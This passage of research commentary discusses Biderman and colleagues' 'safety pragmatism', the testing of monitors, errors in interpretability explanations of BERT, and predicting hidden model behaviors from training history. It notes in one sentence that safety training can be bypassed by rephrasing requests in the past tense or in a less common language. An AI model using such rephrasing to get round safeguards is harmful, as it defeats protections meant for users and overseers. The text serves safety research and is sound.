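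Biderman and colleagues discuss a related position they call safety pragmatism, which puts reducing harm now ahead of deeper understanding. They agree that short-term measures are often necessary, but point out that safety training can fail when a user rephrases a request in the past tense or asks in a less common language. This is a good criticism of relying on fixes made after training, but a weaker one of monitoring, because an inspector can test a monitor on such requests without knowing how the model's circuits developed.

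However, an explanation of a model can be wrong even when the model is fixed. Biderman and colleagues describe directions in the language model BERT that seemed to represent simple concepts, partly because the researchers had looked at too narrow a range of text. Testing an explanation on different kinds of input, or comparing the model with an untrained copy, can catch such errors without retraining the model.

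Knowing a model's training history would help most in finding behavior that no test triggers. If researchers knew which training conditions produce a hidden behavior, they could look for it in any model trained that way. That knowledge is still far off. Developers can predict a model's average error in advance and, to some extent, its scores on certain benchmarks. But nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorize, even though Biderman and colleagues see good progress in that area.
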